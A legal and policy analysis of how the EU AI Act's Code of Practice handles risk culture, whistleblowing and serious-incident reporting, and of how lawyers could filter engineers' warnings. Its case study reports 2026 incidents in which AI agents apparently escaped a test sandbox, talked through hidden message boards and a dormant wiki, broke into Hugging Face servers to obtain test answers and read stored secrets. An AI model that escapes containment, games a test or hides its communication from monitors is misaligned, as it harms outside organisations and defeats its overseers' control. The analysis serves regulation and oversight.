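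But the company only has to keep track of what it has done. If it never ran a survey, it has no results to hand over, and it can point out that surveys are only an example. Measure 10.1 also does not require the kind of statistics on internal reports that the second draft suggested. The Code requires companies to keep documentation for at least ten years after a model reaches the market, but that rule follows a list of technical documents, and it is not clear that it covers evidence of culture.

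Companies also do not have to keep this evidence in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. This avoids a lot of pointless filing, but it lets someone at the company, quite possibly in the legal department, select the material after learning what the regulator wants to know. An official who asks for "examples of internal reports and your response" may receive only reports that the company handled well. It would be better to request every report from a given quarter, in its original wording and with all later versions.

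Documents are a poor way to study a company's culture. The third draft committed signatories to giving the AI Office clarifications on request, "including via further documentation or interviews", but Measure 10.1 in the final text does not mention interviews. The AI Office can still ask to speak to staff as part of its dialogue with a company, but the company would probably choose whom to send.

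Outsiders see even less. The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), part of an index that grades AI companies on safety, uses Measure 8.3 as a benchmark and highlights the annual notice to workers and the publication of the whistleblower policy. These are among the few indicators that anyone can check on a website. It noted that no whistleblower or retaliation incidents at Anthropic had become public since the summer 2025 edition of the index. That is mildly reassuring about retaliation, but it does not show what happens to warnings that stay inside the company.

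### Whether the indicators bind a signatory

Descriptions of the Code differ in how binding they make it sound. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says signatories "must" ensure a strong risk culture and protections for whistleblowers. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, writes more cautiously that providers are "expected to foster" a healthy risk culture, for example by periodically informing employees of the whistleblower policy.

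The best argument that the indicators bind in practice is that signatories have promised to promote a healthy risk culture, and the list is the Code's only guidance on what that looks like. A company that shows none of the seven indicators, and no other evidence of such a culture, can hardly claim to have kept its promise. The signatories also accept, in a recital, that the Code's measures must be read in light of their objective, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A company that punishes people for reporting such risks works against that objective.

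The requirement to take "appropriate measures" could also become stricter over time. The glossary allows a company to meet it through best practice, meaning whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and another recital recognises that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. If most providers come to run anonymous surveys and publish their whistleblower policies, a company that does neither will have to explain what it does instead. (It could object that "appropriate measures" relates only to people with assigned responsibilities, and not to the culture as a whole.)

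The AI Office can influence signatories' risk culture even without a strict legal obligation. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the Code the "default and straightforward means" of demonstrating compliance. An official asking a signatory about its culture will naturally work through the seven indicators, and a company that expects those questions will prepare answers.

In the third draft, the drafters thought they could derive a non-retaliation requirement from Article 55(1)(b), which binds every provider of a systemic-risk model. The reasoning is plausible, because a company that frightens its staff into silence loses information it needs to mitigate risk. The Commission could use the same argument against a provider that never signed the Code.

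The case against treating the indicators as requirements is strong and relies mainly on the wording. The drafters called the indicators "examples" and joined them with "and/or". They wrote stricter lists elsewhere. A company must meet "all of the following" conditions to benefit from the presumption in Measure 8.1, and the allocation of resources under Measure 8.2 "will include" four items. Under the glossary, "including" introduces a list that sets a minimum, but the drafters did not use that word to introduce the seven indicators. Purposive interpretation can resolve doubt about what a word means, but turning examples into requirements would go much further.

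The drafting history supports the same reading. The drafters replaced a binding promise not to retaliate with an example, so it is difficult to argue that the change made no difference. The promise's origin in Article 55 does not help that argument much, since a court could reply that the legislators dealt with whistleblowers separately, in Article 87. Companies also have little to gain from treating the list as compulsory. Under the third draft, a company that followed certain international or US risk management standards was presumed to meet the risk culture measure. The final text contains no such presumption, so even a company that shows all seven signs cannot be sure that it has done enough.

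On balance, the indicators are not separate obligations. For instance, a signatory does not need staff surveys if it can show in another way that people speak openly about risk. But one proven case of retaliation would be strong evidence against a healthy culture, even if the company had good survey results and policies. A company that demoted an engineer for going to the AI Office would find it very hard to argue that it had kept its commitment under Measure 8.3.

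A company that filters warnings is harder to fault, because it can publish its whistleblower policy, remind staff of it every year, report good survey results and truthfully state that it has never punished anyone for speaking up. The AI Office could still object that communication was unclear or that the company did not act on reports appropriately, but it would need to see both the engineer's original message and the version that replaced it, and Measure 8.3 does not require the company to keep the original.

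## The duty to track and report serious incidents

The rules on serious incidents require companies to keep records and, unlike the promise of a healthy risk culture, are based on binding law. Under Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible measures to correct them. The provider must report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". As of July 2025, only the EU and China had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

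Commitment 9 sets out how signatories should find incidents, what a report must contain and how many days amount to undue delay, none of which the Act specifies. It may also give a company's lawyers their best reason to hold back an engineer's warning.

### From the first sign to the final report

Measure 9.1, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, deals with finding incidents. Signatories consider the Code's suggested methods for monitoring models after release and review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. To help users, and companies that modify the model or build on it, report what they know, Signatories tell them about any direct reporting channels. All the sources that Measure 9.1 itself names are outside the company, and it does not mention the company's own engineers, who will often know first.

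Measure 9.2 lists nine items that a signatory must track, document and report. Suppose that staff at a signatory learn on 1 March that one of its models broke into a logistics company's server during a security test on 27 February. The items might then look like this:

| Item | Possible content in the example |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | 27 February, for about three hours |
| 2. The harm and who suffered it | The model read delivery records belonging to the logistics company |
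| 3. The chain of events that led to the incident | Staff left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake, and the model attacked a real server |
| 4. The model | Its name and version |
| 5. A description of the material on the model's involvement | Test logs and the logistics company's server logs |
| 6. The company's response | Staff stopped the test and informed the logistics company |
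| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Warn other developers that use the same test software |
| 8. A root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs and any failed safeguards | The commands the model wrote, its instructions, and why nothing blocked the connection |
| 9. Patterns from monitoring after release that are probably connected, such as data on near misses | Four cases in which the same model, in customers' hands, tried to enter outside servers and failed |

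The first seven items belong in the initial report. The company only has to report what it knows, but it must say where it lacks information. It may redact the report only as far as other EU law requires, for example to protect personal data. Fear of a lawsuit is not a ground for redaction. This rule applies to the report, not to the internal messages behind it.

Measure 9.3 sets the deadline for the initial report according to which of four categories of incident the model led to. Article 3(49) of the Act, which defines "serious incident", lists three of them.

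| What the model led to | Deadline | Listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the exfiltration of model weights | 5 days | No |
| A person's death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

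The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The deadline also applies if the signatory only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm. The only exception is for "exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

In the example, the initial report is due by 6 March. The company must then send an interim report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. If it files the initial report on 6 March, the first interim report is due by 3 April. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. If the company resolves the incident on 1 May, the final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days, by 30 June.

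Only the final report has to include a complete root cause analysis. A company that wants to avoid writing one could therefore leave an incident unresolved for a long time, provided it submits a report every four weeks.

Under Measure 9.4, the company keeps its documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. If it finishes the root cause analysis on 30 June, after the incident, it keeps that document for at least five years from 30 June.

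### The Commission's template

On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents. Its fields follow the information required under Commitment 9, and providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025). The law firm act legal pointed out in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the template has no field to show whether a report is initial, interim or final, even though reporting happens in stages.

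A bigger omission in Measure 9.2 is the date when someone at the company first noticed the incident. The nine items include the dates of the incident itself, but the AI Office also needs the date of discovery to tell from a report whether the company met the five-day deadline.

The Commission has drafted a better form for a different duty, the one in Article 73 of the Act, which requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some recruitment and credit-scoring tools, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The draft, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has one field for the date and time of detection and another for the date on which the company became aware that the incident was reportable. The authorities would at least have reason to ask about a long gap between the two.

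### Is a cybersecurity breach a serious incident?

Under Article 3(49), the harm must result, directly or indirectly, from "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". This wording fits Article 55 badly, because a model is only a component of an AI system. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, acknowledges that the Act defines a serious incident "only in relation to AI systems". For models, it refers to Commitment 9 and to the Commission's guidelines for providers. The legislators evidently wanted to cover models too, since *Recital 115* of the Act describes the duty as arising when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident".

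The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. This gap is harder to dismiss, because under the Code's glossary the Act's definition of a term prevails over any other interpretation. On a strict reading, the five-day deadline therefore applies only to a breach that also leads to one of the harms the Act lists.

The breach on 27 February might not qualify as a serious incident. Nobody died, and we assume that the server is not critical infrastructure and worked normally again the next day. The draft guidance, which interprets the same definition for high-risk systems, treats damage to property as serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose. Infringements of fundamental rights would be reportable only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. A few hours of access to delivery records would probably meet neither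 test.

But under the strict reading, the five-day deadline would rarely apply. It would hardly ever cover the theft of a model's weights, which may harm nobody for months, even though the drafters expressly mentioned exfiltration. They probably meant a serious breach to be enough by itself, and the Commission takes the same view in its guidelines for providers. The Commission will base its enforcement on these non-binding guidelines, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. A company that has not signed the Code has a better chance of persuading a court to adopt the strict reading, since it never accepted the Code's list.

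In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Commentators disagreed about whether the attack was a serious incident under the AI Act. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that the Act's definition arguably does not cover it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

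Near misses are further still from the Act's definition. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies report data on near misses only as part of item 9 of a serious incident report, so an actual incident has to happen first. If a firewall had stopped the model on 27 February, the company would have had nothing to report, even if the model had tried to break into the server 50 times. Some strange behaviour fits none of the Code's categories cleanly, because it is neither a near miss nor an obvious incident. In September 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) described one example, in which AI agents had written about 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki.

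Someone therefore has to decide whether an event is a serious incident, and that is partly a legal question. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* notes that it is unclear how companies can apply this threshold uniformly in the parallel procedure for high-risk systems. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the vague or undefined terms in Article 3(49). A lawyer who reads the engineers' warning on 2 March to classify the breach is doing necessary work, but it becomes a problem if the warning goes no further than the lawyer.

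### When the company became "aware"

The Code does not define "aware" or specify whose knowledge counts, so it can be unclear when the five-day period for reporting a breach begins. Suppose a company's legal department receives a warning about a breach on 2 March but does not tell the responsible executives until 21 March. If the company became aware on 1 March, the day before the legal department received the warning, its report was due on 6 March and is already 15 days late when the executives hear of the breach. If it became aware only on 21 March, the report is due on 26 March.

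The company can reasonably argue for 21 March. It may employ thousands of people, and most people wouldn't say it knew about an incident because one engineer half understood a log entry. Measure 8.1 expects the company to choose who manages systemic risk and responds to serious incidents, so it seems natural to count from the day these people find out. It would also be harsh for a company to miss a deadline because an intern forgot to forward a message.

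The case for 1 March is stronger. Measure 9.3 refers to "Signatories" becoming aware, not to the "management body", the term Commitment 8 uses for the people at the top. Staff knew on 1 March that the model was involved. If only executives' knowledge counted, a company could postpone its deadline by passing on bad news slowly. That would make the deadline pointless, and the signatories have agreed to read the Code in light of its purpose.

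The intern's forgetfulness doesn't help the company, because its lawyers had the warning on 2 March. In-house lawyers are part of the company, and they were reviewing the message because it might have legal consequences. It would be strange if a company could know enough to have its lawyers examine a breach but not be aware of it. Even a court that disregarded the engineers' knowledge should therefore count from 2 March, which makes the report due by 7 March.

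The company might argue that it knew about the breach but needed until 21 March to work out that it was reportable. The draft form for high-risk systems gives this some support because it separates the date a provider detects an incident from the date it becomes aware that the incident is reportable. But the deadlines in Measure 9.3 run from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the measure does not mention legal classification. Even for high-risk systems, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) interprets the Act to mean that the deadline starts once a provider knows of a "potentially serious incident" and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it.

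Careful legal review does not need three weeks either, because the company can file an incomplete report and correct it later. The draft guidance notes that the EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires operators in critical sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

Even if a company won the argument about 21 March, it could still be in breach. Taking 20 days to get a warning to the people in charge is hard to reconcile with reporting "without undue delay", or with the promise of appropriate processes in Commitment 9. But the AI Office would then have to prove that the company's processes were inadequate, which is much more work than comparing two dates.

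### How the duty can lead to legal filtering

The three-week delay could be accidental, but the duty also gives a company reasons to cause such a delay. The countdown starts when the company becomes aware of a breach, so it has an interest in controlling who learns of the breach and when. A reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the duty, so a single sentence such as "I think our model did this" may oblige the company to report. Its lawyers may therefore prefer an engineer to write that the team "observed unusual traffic".

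Once the company has reported, it has to explain what went wrong. The root cause analysis must describe "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations", so the company produces a signed account of how its own safeguards failed. It must keep this account for at least five years. During that time, the AI Office may ask for it, and so may the logistics company's lawyers if the dispute goes to court. (Legal privilege, the right to withhold certain communications with lawyers from courts or authorities, may protect some of the documents, which is another reason to send warnings through the legal department.)

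Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes similar risks under Article 73. The law firm tells clients that reports often lead to further action by the authorities, who may order measures such as a recall within seven days, and it warns of fines and civil claims if companies do not comply. But it advises them to preserve evidence and define who is responsible for reporting, which is the opposite of filtering, although a law firm would be unlikely to recommend filtering in a public newsletter.

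Whether filtering saves a company money depends partly on the chance of discovery. Suppose a company expects a report to cost it EUR 20 million in investigations, repairs and claims, and silence to cost it EUR 100 million in total if the AI Office finds out. If it cared only about money, it would stay silent when it put the chance of discovery below 20%. The figures are invented, and real companies also have consciences and reputations, but the chance of discovery does vary between incidents. The logistics company may find traces of the break-in and call the police. If a model copies its own weights to a server that its developer rents, as in the earlier example, perhaps only one engineer knows.

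The incentive to filter is therefore strongest for incidents that outsiders cannot see. These include early signs that a company is losing control of a model, which are among the warnings the Code's drafters most wanted companies to act on.

### Reasons to think the duty discourages filtering

Companies that report an incident have some protection. Under the Code's recitals, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential under Article 78 of the Act. The draft form for high-risk systems includes a disclaimer that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. act legal compares the principle that a report is not an admission to EU data protection law, under which reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

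This reassurance is helpful but limited. A recital in a voluntary code does not bind a court hearing the logistics company's claim. A document can also be damaging without containing an admission of fault. For example, a claimant's lawyer would want to use a plain statement of fact such as "Nobody had tested whether the firewall worked."

The requirement to keep records before an incident occurs is a better safeguard, because good logs make it riskier to reword what happened. If the company logs its tests automatically, the log of 27 February contains the commands that the model sent to the server. A lawyer can change "our model broke into a server" to "we observed unusual traffic" in a memo, but anyone who later compares the memo with the log will suspect a cover-up.

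For a log to serve as a warning, someone must still read it, understand it and tell a person who can stop the tests, and filtering can interrupt that process. The Code is also vague about which records must exist beforehand. A recital mentions the idea, but the Measures do not list any records. Measures 9.1 to 9.4 also do not expressly forbid a company from tampering with the evidence. Article 73 is stricter for high-risk systems. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, and the draft guidance gives modified log files as an example of what to look for.

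The best reply to the argument is that a company can break the law by not knowing about a serious incident. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers to track and document serious incidents as well as report them, and the maximum fine is the same for failing to track as for failing to report. Saying that nobody told the executives therefore comes close to admitting a violation. A competent lawyer who understood this would want the warning of 1 March to reach the responsible executives the same day, because the company might have only five days left to report.

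This should persuade a cautious company, particularly when outsiders are likely to discover the incident. It is less convincing when they are unlikely to, because the AI Office cannot fine a company until it finds out that something went untracked. The company can also argue that the event was never a serious incident, so it had nothing to track. If a breach causes none of the listed harms, the unclear definition gives the company an excuse both for not reporting it and for having no records of it.

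On balance, the duty protects raw data better than it protects staff's interpretations of it. A company has good reason to keep its logs, because it needs them for engineering and the AI Office will expect to see them. It has much less reason to keep a record of an engineer's view that the model caused a breach, that this could happen again and that the company should suspend the model. Executives need such assessments, however, because few of them will ever read the logs.

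The AI Office could weaken the incentive without new legislation, since the signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in line with the AI Office's guidance. That guidance could state that a company is aware of an incident once anyone who works on testing, security or legal review knows that the model was involved. The AI Office could also add two fields to the template, for the date a staff member first raised the matter and the date the responsible executive received the original message. In the example, the company would have to enter 1 March and 21 March and explain the difference.

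## The incidents of 2026: what was reported to the AI Office and what was not

OpenAI staff saw the first signs of trouble in late May 2026, and in July the company's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the AI Office of that breach but not of two other incidents that involved its models and outside websites.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable model that it used only internally could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test took place in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, and the company had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Agents built on the two models escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

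OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), the two organisations found that about 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat and that about 700 had taken part in the attack.

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, takes the timeline from OpenAI's report. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board inside the company's network and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test could continue. The agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also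 broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that these included credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI also notified the AI Office. Whether it met the Code's five-day deadline depends on when it became "aware" that its models were involved, which in turn depends on whose knowledge counts. The signs in May and June could not have started the reporting period, because the breach had not happened yet, but they belong in the root cause analysis. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

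### The incidents that OpenAI did not report

Besides their internal message board, the agents used a dormant German-language wiki as another, leaving about 18,000 posts on it. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September 2026.

The same article covers a third incident. On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language. The researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact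 with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that the AI Act required the missing report. According to Euractiv, the Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that there was no report, not that there should have been one. Earlier in September, however, the Commission had publicly urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. Euractiv infers from the one notification that OpenAI may interpret the duty rather narrowly, since the Hugging Face breach seems to be its most serious known incident.

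Anthropic announced at the end of July that its Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. The company's September 2026 review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four such incidents. There appears to be no public record of whether Anthropic reported any of them to the AI Office as a serious incident.

| Incident | When it happened | How it became public | Report to the AI Office |
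|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | July 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed the breach, then OpenAI its own role | Yes |
| German-language website | By early September 2026 | Press reports, which OpenAI confirmed | No |
| RubyGems | May 2026 | Independent researchers | No formal report |
| Anthropic's incidents | During tests that Anthropic disclosed from July 2026 | Anthropic disclosed them | Not publicly known |

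Outside the EU's system, companies have also been slow to tell governments and the public about incidents. Fischer and Presta recount that after OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. Under the Code, an unfinished investigation would not justify a delay, because initial reports can be incomplete.

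### Did OpenAI have to report them?

The first dispute is about harm. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Hugging Face breach meets the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it killed or injured nobody, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and caused no serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch nevertheless consider it reportable.

The objection is weak for OpenAI, which accepted the Code's list of incidents when it signed. Outsiders running code on 41 production servers is a clear example of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's notification also suggests that it thought the duty applied, although a cautious company might notify the AI Office without accepting that it had to.

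The second dispute, over whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing, is harder to resolve. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, argues that all the duties for general-purpose models, including incident reporting, apply only once the company has placed the model on the market. It bases this on the exclusion and on the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market". On that reading, the duties would not cover the internal model that drove most of the attack.

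The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run, the first and biggest phase of training. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her there is no clear consensus on this. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market, and thinks applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation.

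The Commission has the better argument about the Act's purpose. A recital mentions incidents caused by a model's "development", and a duty to control dangerous models would achieve little if it began only after the most dangerous tests. But the exclusion is in the Act's binding text, which the recital only helps to interpret. A company therefore has a real argument about a model it never intends to release, but a weaker one about a model it later sells, since the Commission can treat the earlier tests as part of that model's life. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, the Commission could also rely on its part in the attack without settling the question of the internal model.

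The RubyGems dispute is mainly about facts. If the agents only retrieved public information, nothing reportable happened. If they tried to exploit a flaw and failed, it was probably a near miss, which alone does not require a report. Only a successful break-in might count as a serious cybersecurity breach. The company holds most of the evidence that would settle the dispute, and it also makes the initial decision on whether to report.

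The posts on the German-language website are even less likely to count as a serious incident. Thousands of unwanted posts are a nuisance for the site's operator, but they are not obviously a serious breach or serious harm to property. They would still have been highly informative to the AI Office, because they showed that agents from the same company were communicating in places nobody had intended. Even the item on near misses in a serious incident report might not have revealed this communication, because it covers patterns from monitoring after release, which a company could interpret as excluding everything its models do in tests.

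### California's higher threshold

California's SB 53, a state law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the Hugging Face breach might not qualify because three of the law's four categories require actual harm. The strictest standard in those three is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

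The fourth category covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena, who wrote in July, go through these conditions one by one:

- The models used stolen information to complete the test, which may count as deception. But public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
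- The test was meant to measure their skill at cyberattacks in a controlled environment. It was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
- The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest to show, because the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

California officials have since said that the breach did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Laws in New York and Illinois that take effect at the beginning of 2027 use essentially the same definition but shorten the reporting period to 72 hours.

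The Code's threshold for cybersecurity breaches is much lower than SB 53's, because the Code requires neither a minimum cost nor deception. A company that has to comply with both might therefore report an incident to the AI Office but not to the California authorities. SB 53 also gives lawyers a reason to care how engineers describe a model's behaviour. Engineers could describe the same logs as "the agents hid this from our monitoring" or "the agents used an undocumented channel", but only the first description is evidence of deception.

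### What the Commission has asked

On 29 August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, received them, according to 虎嗅网. The requests covered security, independent external testing and the monitoring of models after release. Virkkunen later said that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

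Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating the two companies over the summer's incidents. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the additional questions the Commission had put to OpenAI and Anthropic by late November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

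The questions that have become public do not cover when staff first raised a concern, how they worded it, or who received it. The AI Office has the power to ask this and may have done so privately. If it has not, a company could list every incident and describe improved safeguards, and the AI Office would still not know whether an engineer had recommended in May that the company stop the test.

The requests have not yet led to a finding of infringement or a fine. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under that theory, the Commission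 would not have to prove that each one was a serious incident, but it would still have to deal with the exclusion for research.

Some observers doubt that asking questions is enough. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes, the signatories complain that the most demanding duties rely on what companies say about themselves. The signatories, who include The Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify those statements. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators scrutinise whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their commitments under the Code. For Commitment 8, this would mean asking about both the systems that failed and the people who received warnings.

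### What staff flagged, and what lawyers did with it

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees raised concerns with top executives months before the breach. In emails the newspaper saw, they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces these passages.

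Some OpenAI staff had raised concerns internally about security practices even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every security report and concern seriously, has dedicated channels for raising them, and acts promptly on flaws that outside researchers report. This reply appears in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times story. Pusateri also acknowledged that the company needed to improve its security faster.

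There appears to be no public evidence that lawyers at OpenAI or Anthropic reworded, delayed or suppressed any of these warnings. The two employees' emails reached top executives in the employees' own words, so legal filtering does not explain why nothing changed. The executives' reason was the release schedule. The incentives against excessive risk-taking mentioned in Measure 8.3 and the independent risk executive in Measure 8.1 are more relevant to this than any reporting route, because even a warning passed on word for word is of little use if the person who receives it mainly wants to meet a launch date.

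The lack of evidence for filtering is some reason to doubt that it happened, since staff who were willing to show reporters an email that executives had ignored might also have shown them one that a lawyer had rewritten. But filtering often leaves no document to leak. OpenAI's technical report is little help, because it contains essentially no reasoning by employees, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. The report states that a team saw agents misbehaving in May and that on-call staff let the test continue in June, but not whether anyone objected or what the on-call staff knew about the team's observations.

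So a warning can be weakened as it passes from one team to another, even when no lawyers are involved. OpenAI's plan to centralise and strengthen its incident response may help with this. Depending on who controls the central team, it could also make it easier to hold reports back, since fewer people would need to agree.

Companies have an incentive to stay silent about incidents that outsiders cannot see, and OpenAI's notifications fit that incentive. It reported the Hugging Face breach, which the victim had already made public, but not the RubyGems activity, which outsiders did not uncover until September. However, OpenAI may have reported the Hugging Face breach because it was much more serious than the other two incidents. Three incidents are too few to show which explanation is right. A serious breach that a company reported before any outsider knew about it, or failed to report until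 an outsider found it, would be stronger evidence.

### Why the aftermath may make lawyers more cautious

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). In a case about foreseeability, a written warning, such as an email sent months earlier complaining about poor monitoring of tests, can be the best evidence against a company because it shows that somebody foresaw the danger.

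Another AI company could learn from this to act on such emails, which is the better lesson, or to make sure that nobody sends them. Avoiding written warnings protects a company less than it seems to, because courts usually also consider what a reasonable company would have foreseen, and a company that had no warnings may have to explain why its staff noticed nothing. But a lawyer who fears one very damaging email may still prefer that the company give that explanation.

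In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Sabin. Such requests make it risky for the company to delete or alter existing records, but they can't preserve information that staff never wrote down.

European law could create a similar worry. Gori told Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether it should be enough for an AI company to say it did not want something to happen, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent it. If they do, they will want to know which warnings the company had and how it responded.

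### Proposed remedies

Several of GovAI's seven recommendations would leave less room for legal filtering. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Under such a rule, OpenAI could hardly have avoided reporting the RubyGems activity by arguing that the alleged attempts had failed or that the models were still in testing.

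A lower threshold could also make a single report attract less attention, if companies came to report near misses routinely. When they report only disasters, every report looks like an admission of fault. But with a lower threshold, more internal messages would trigger a duty, so a lawyer would have more reasons to read them first. Many trivial reports could also make the important ones easier to miss.

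GovAI also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU does not require them, and according to the brief, the voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. An investigator with a legal right to see original messages could detect filtering, provided the originals still exist. GovAI wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve, and this should include internal warnings as well as the models' logs.

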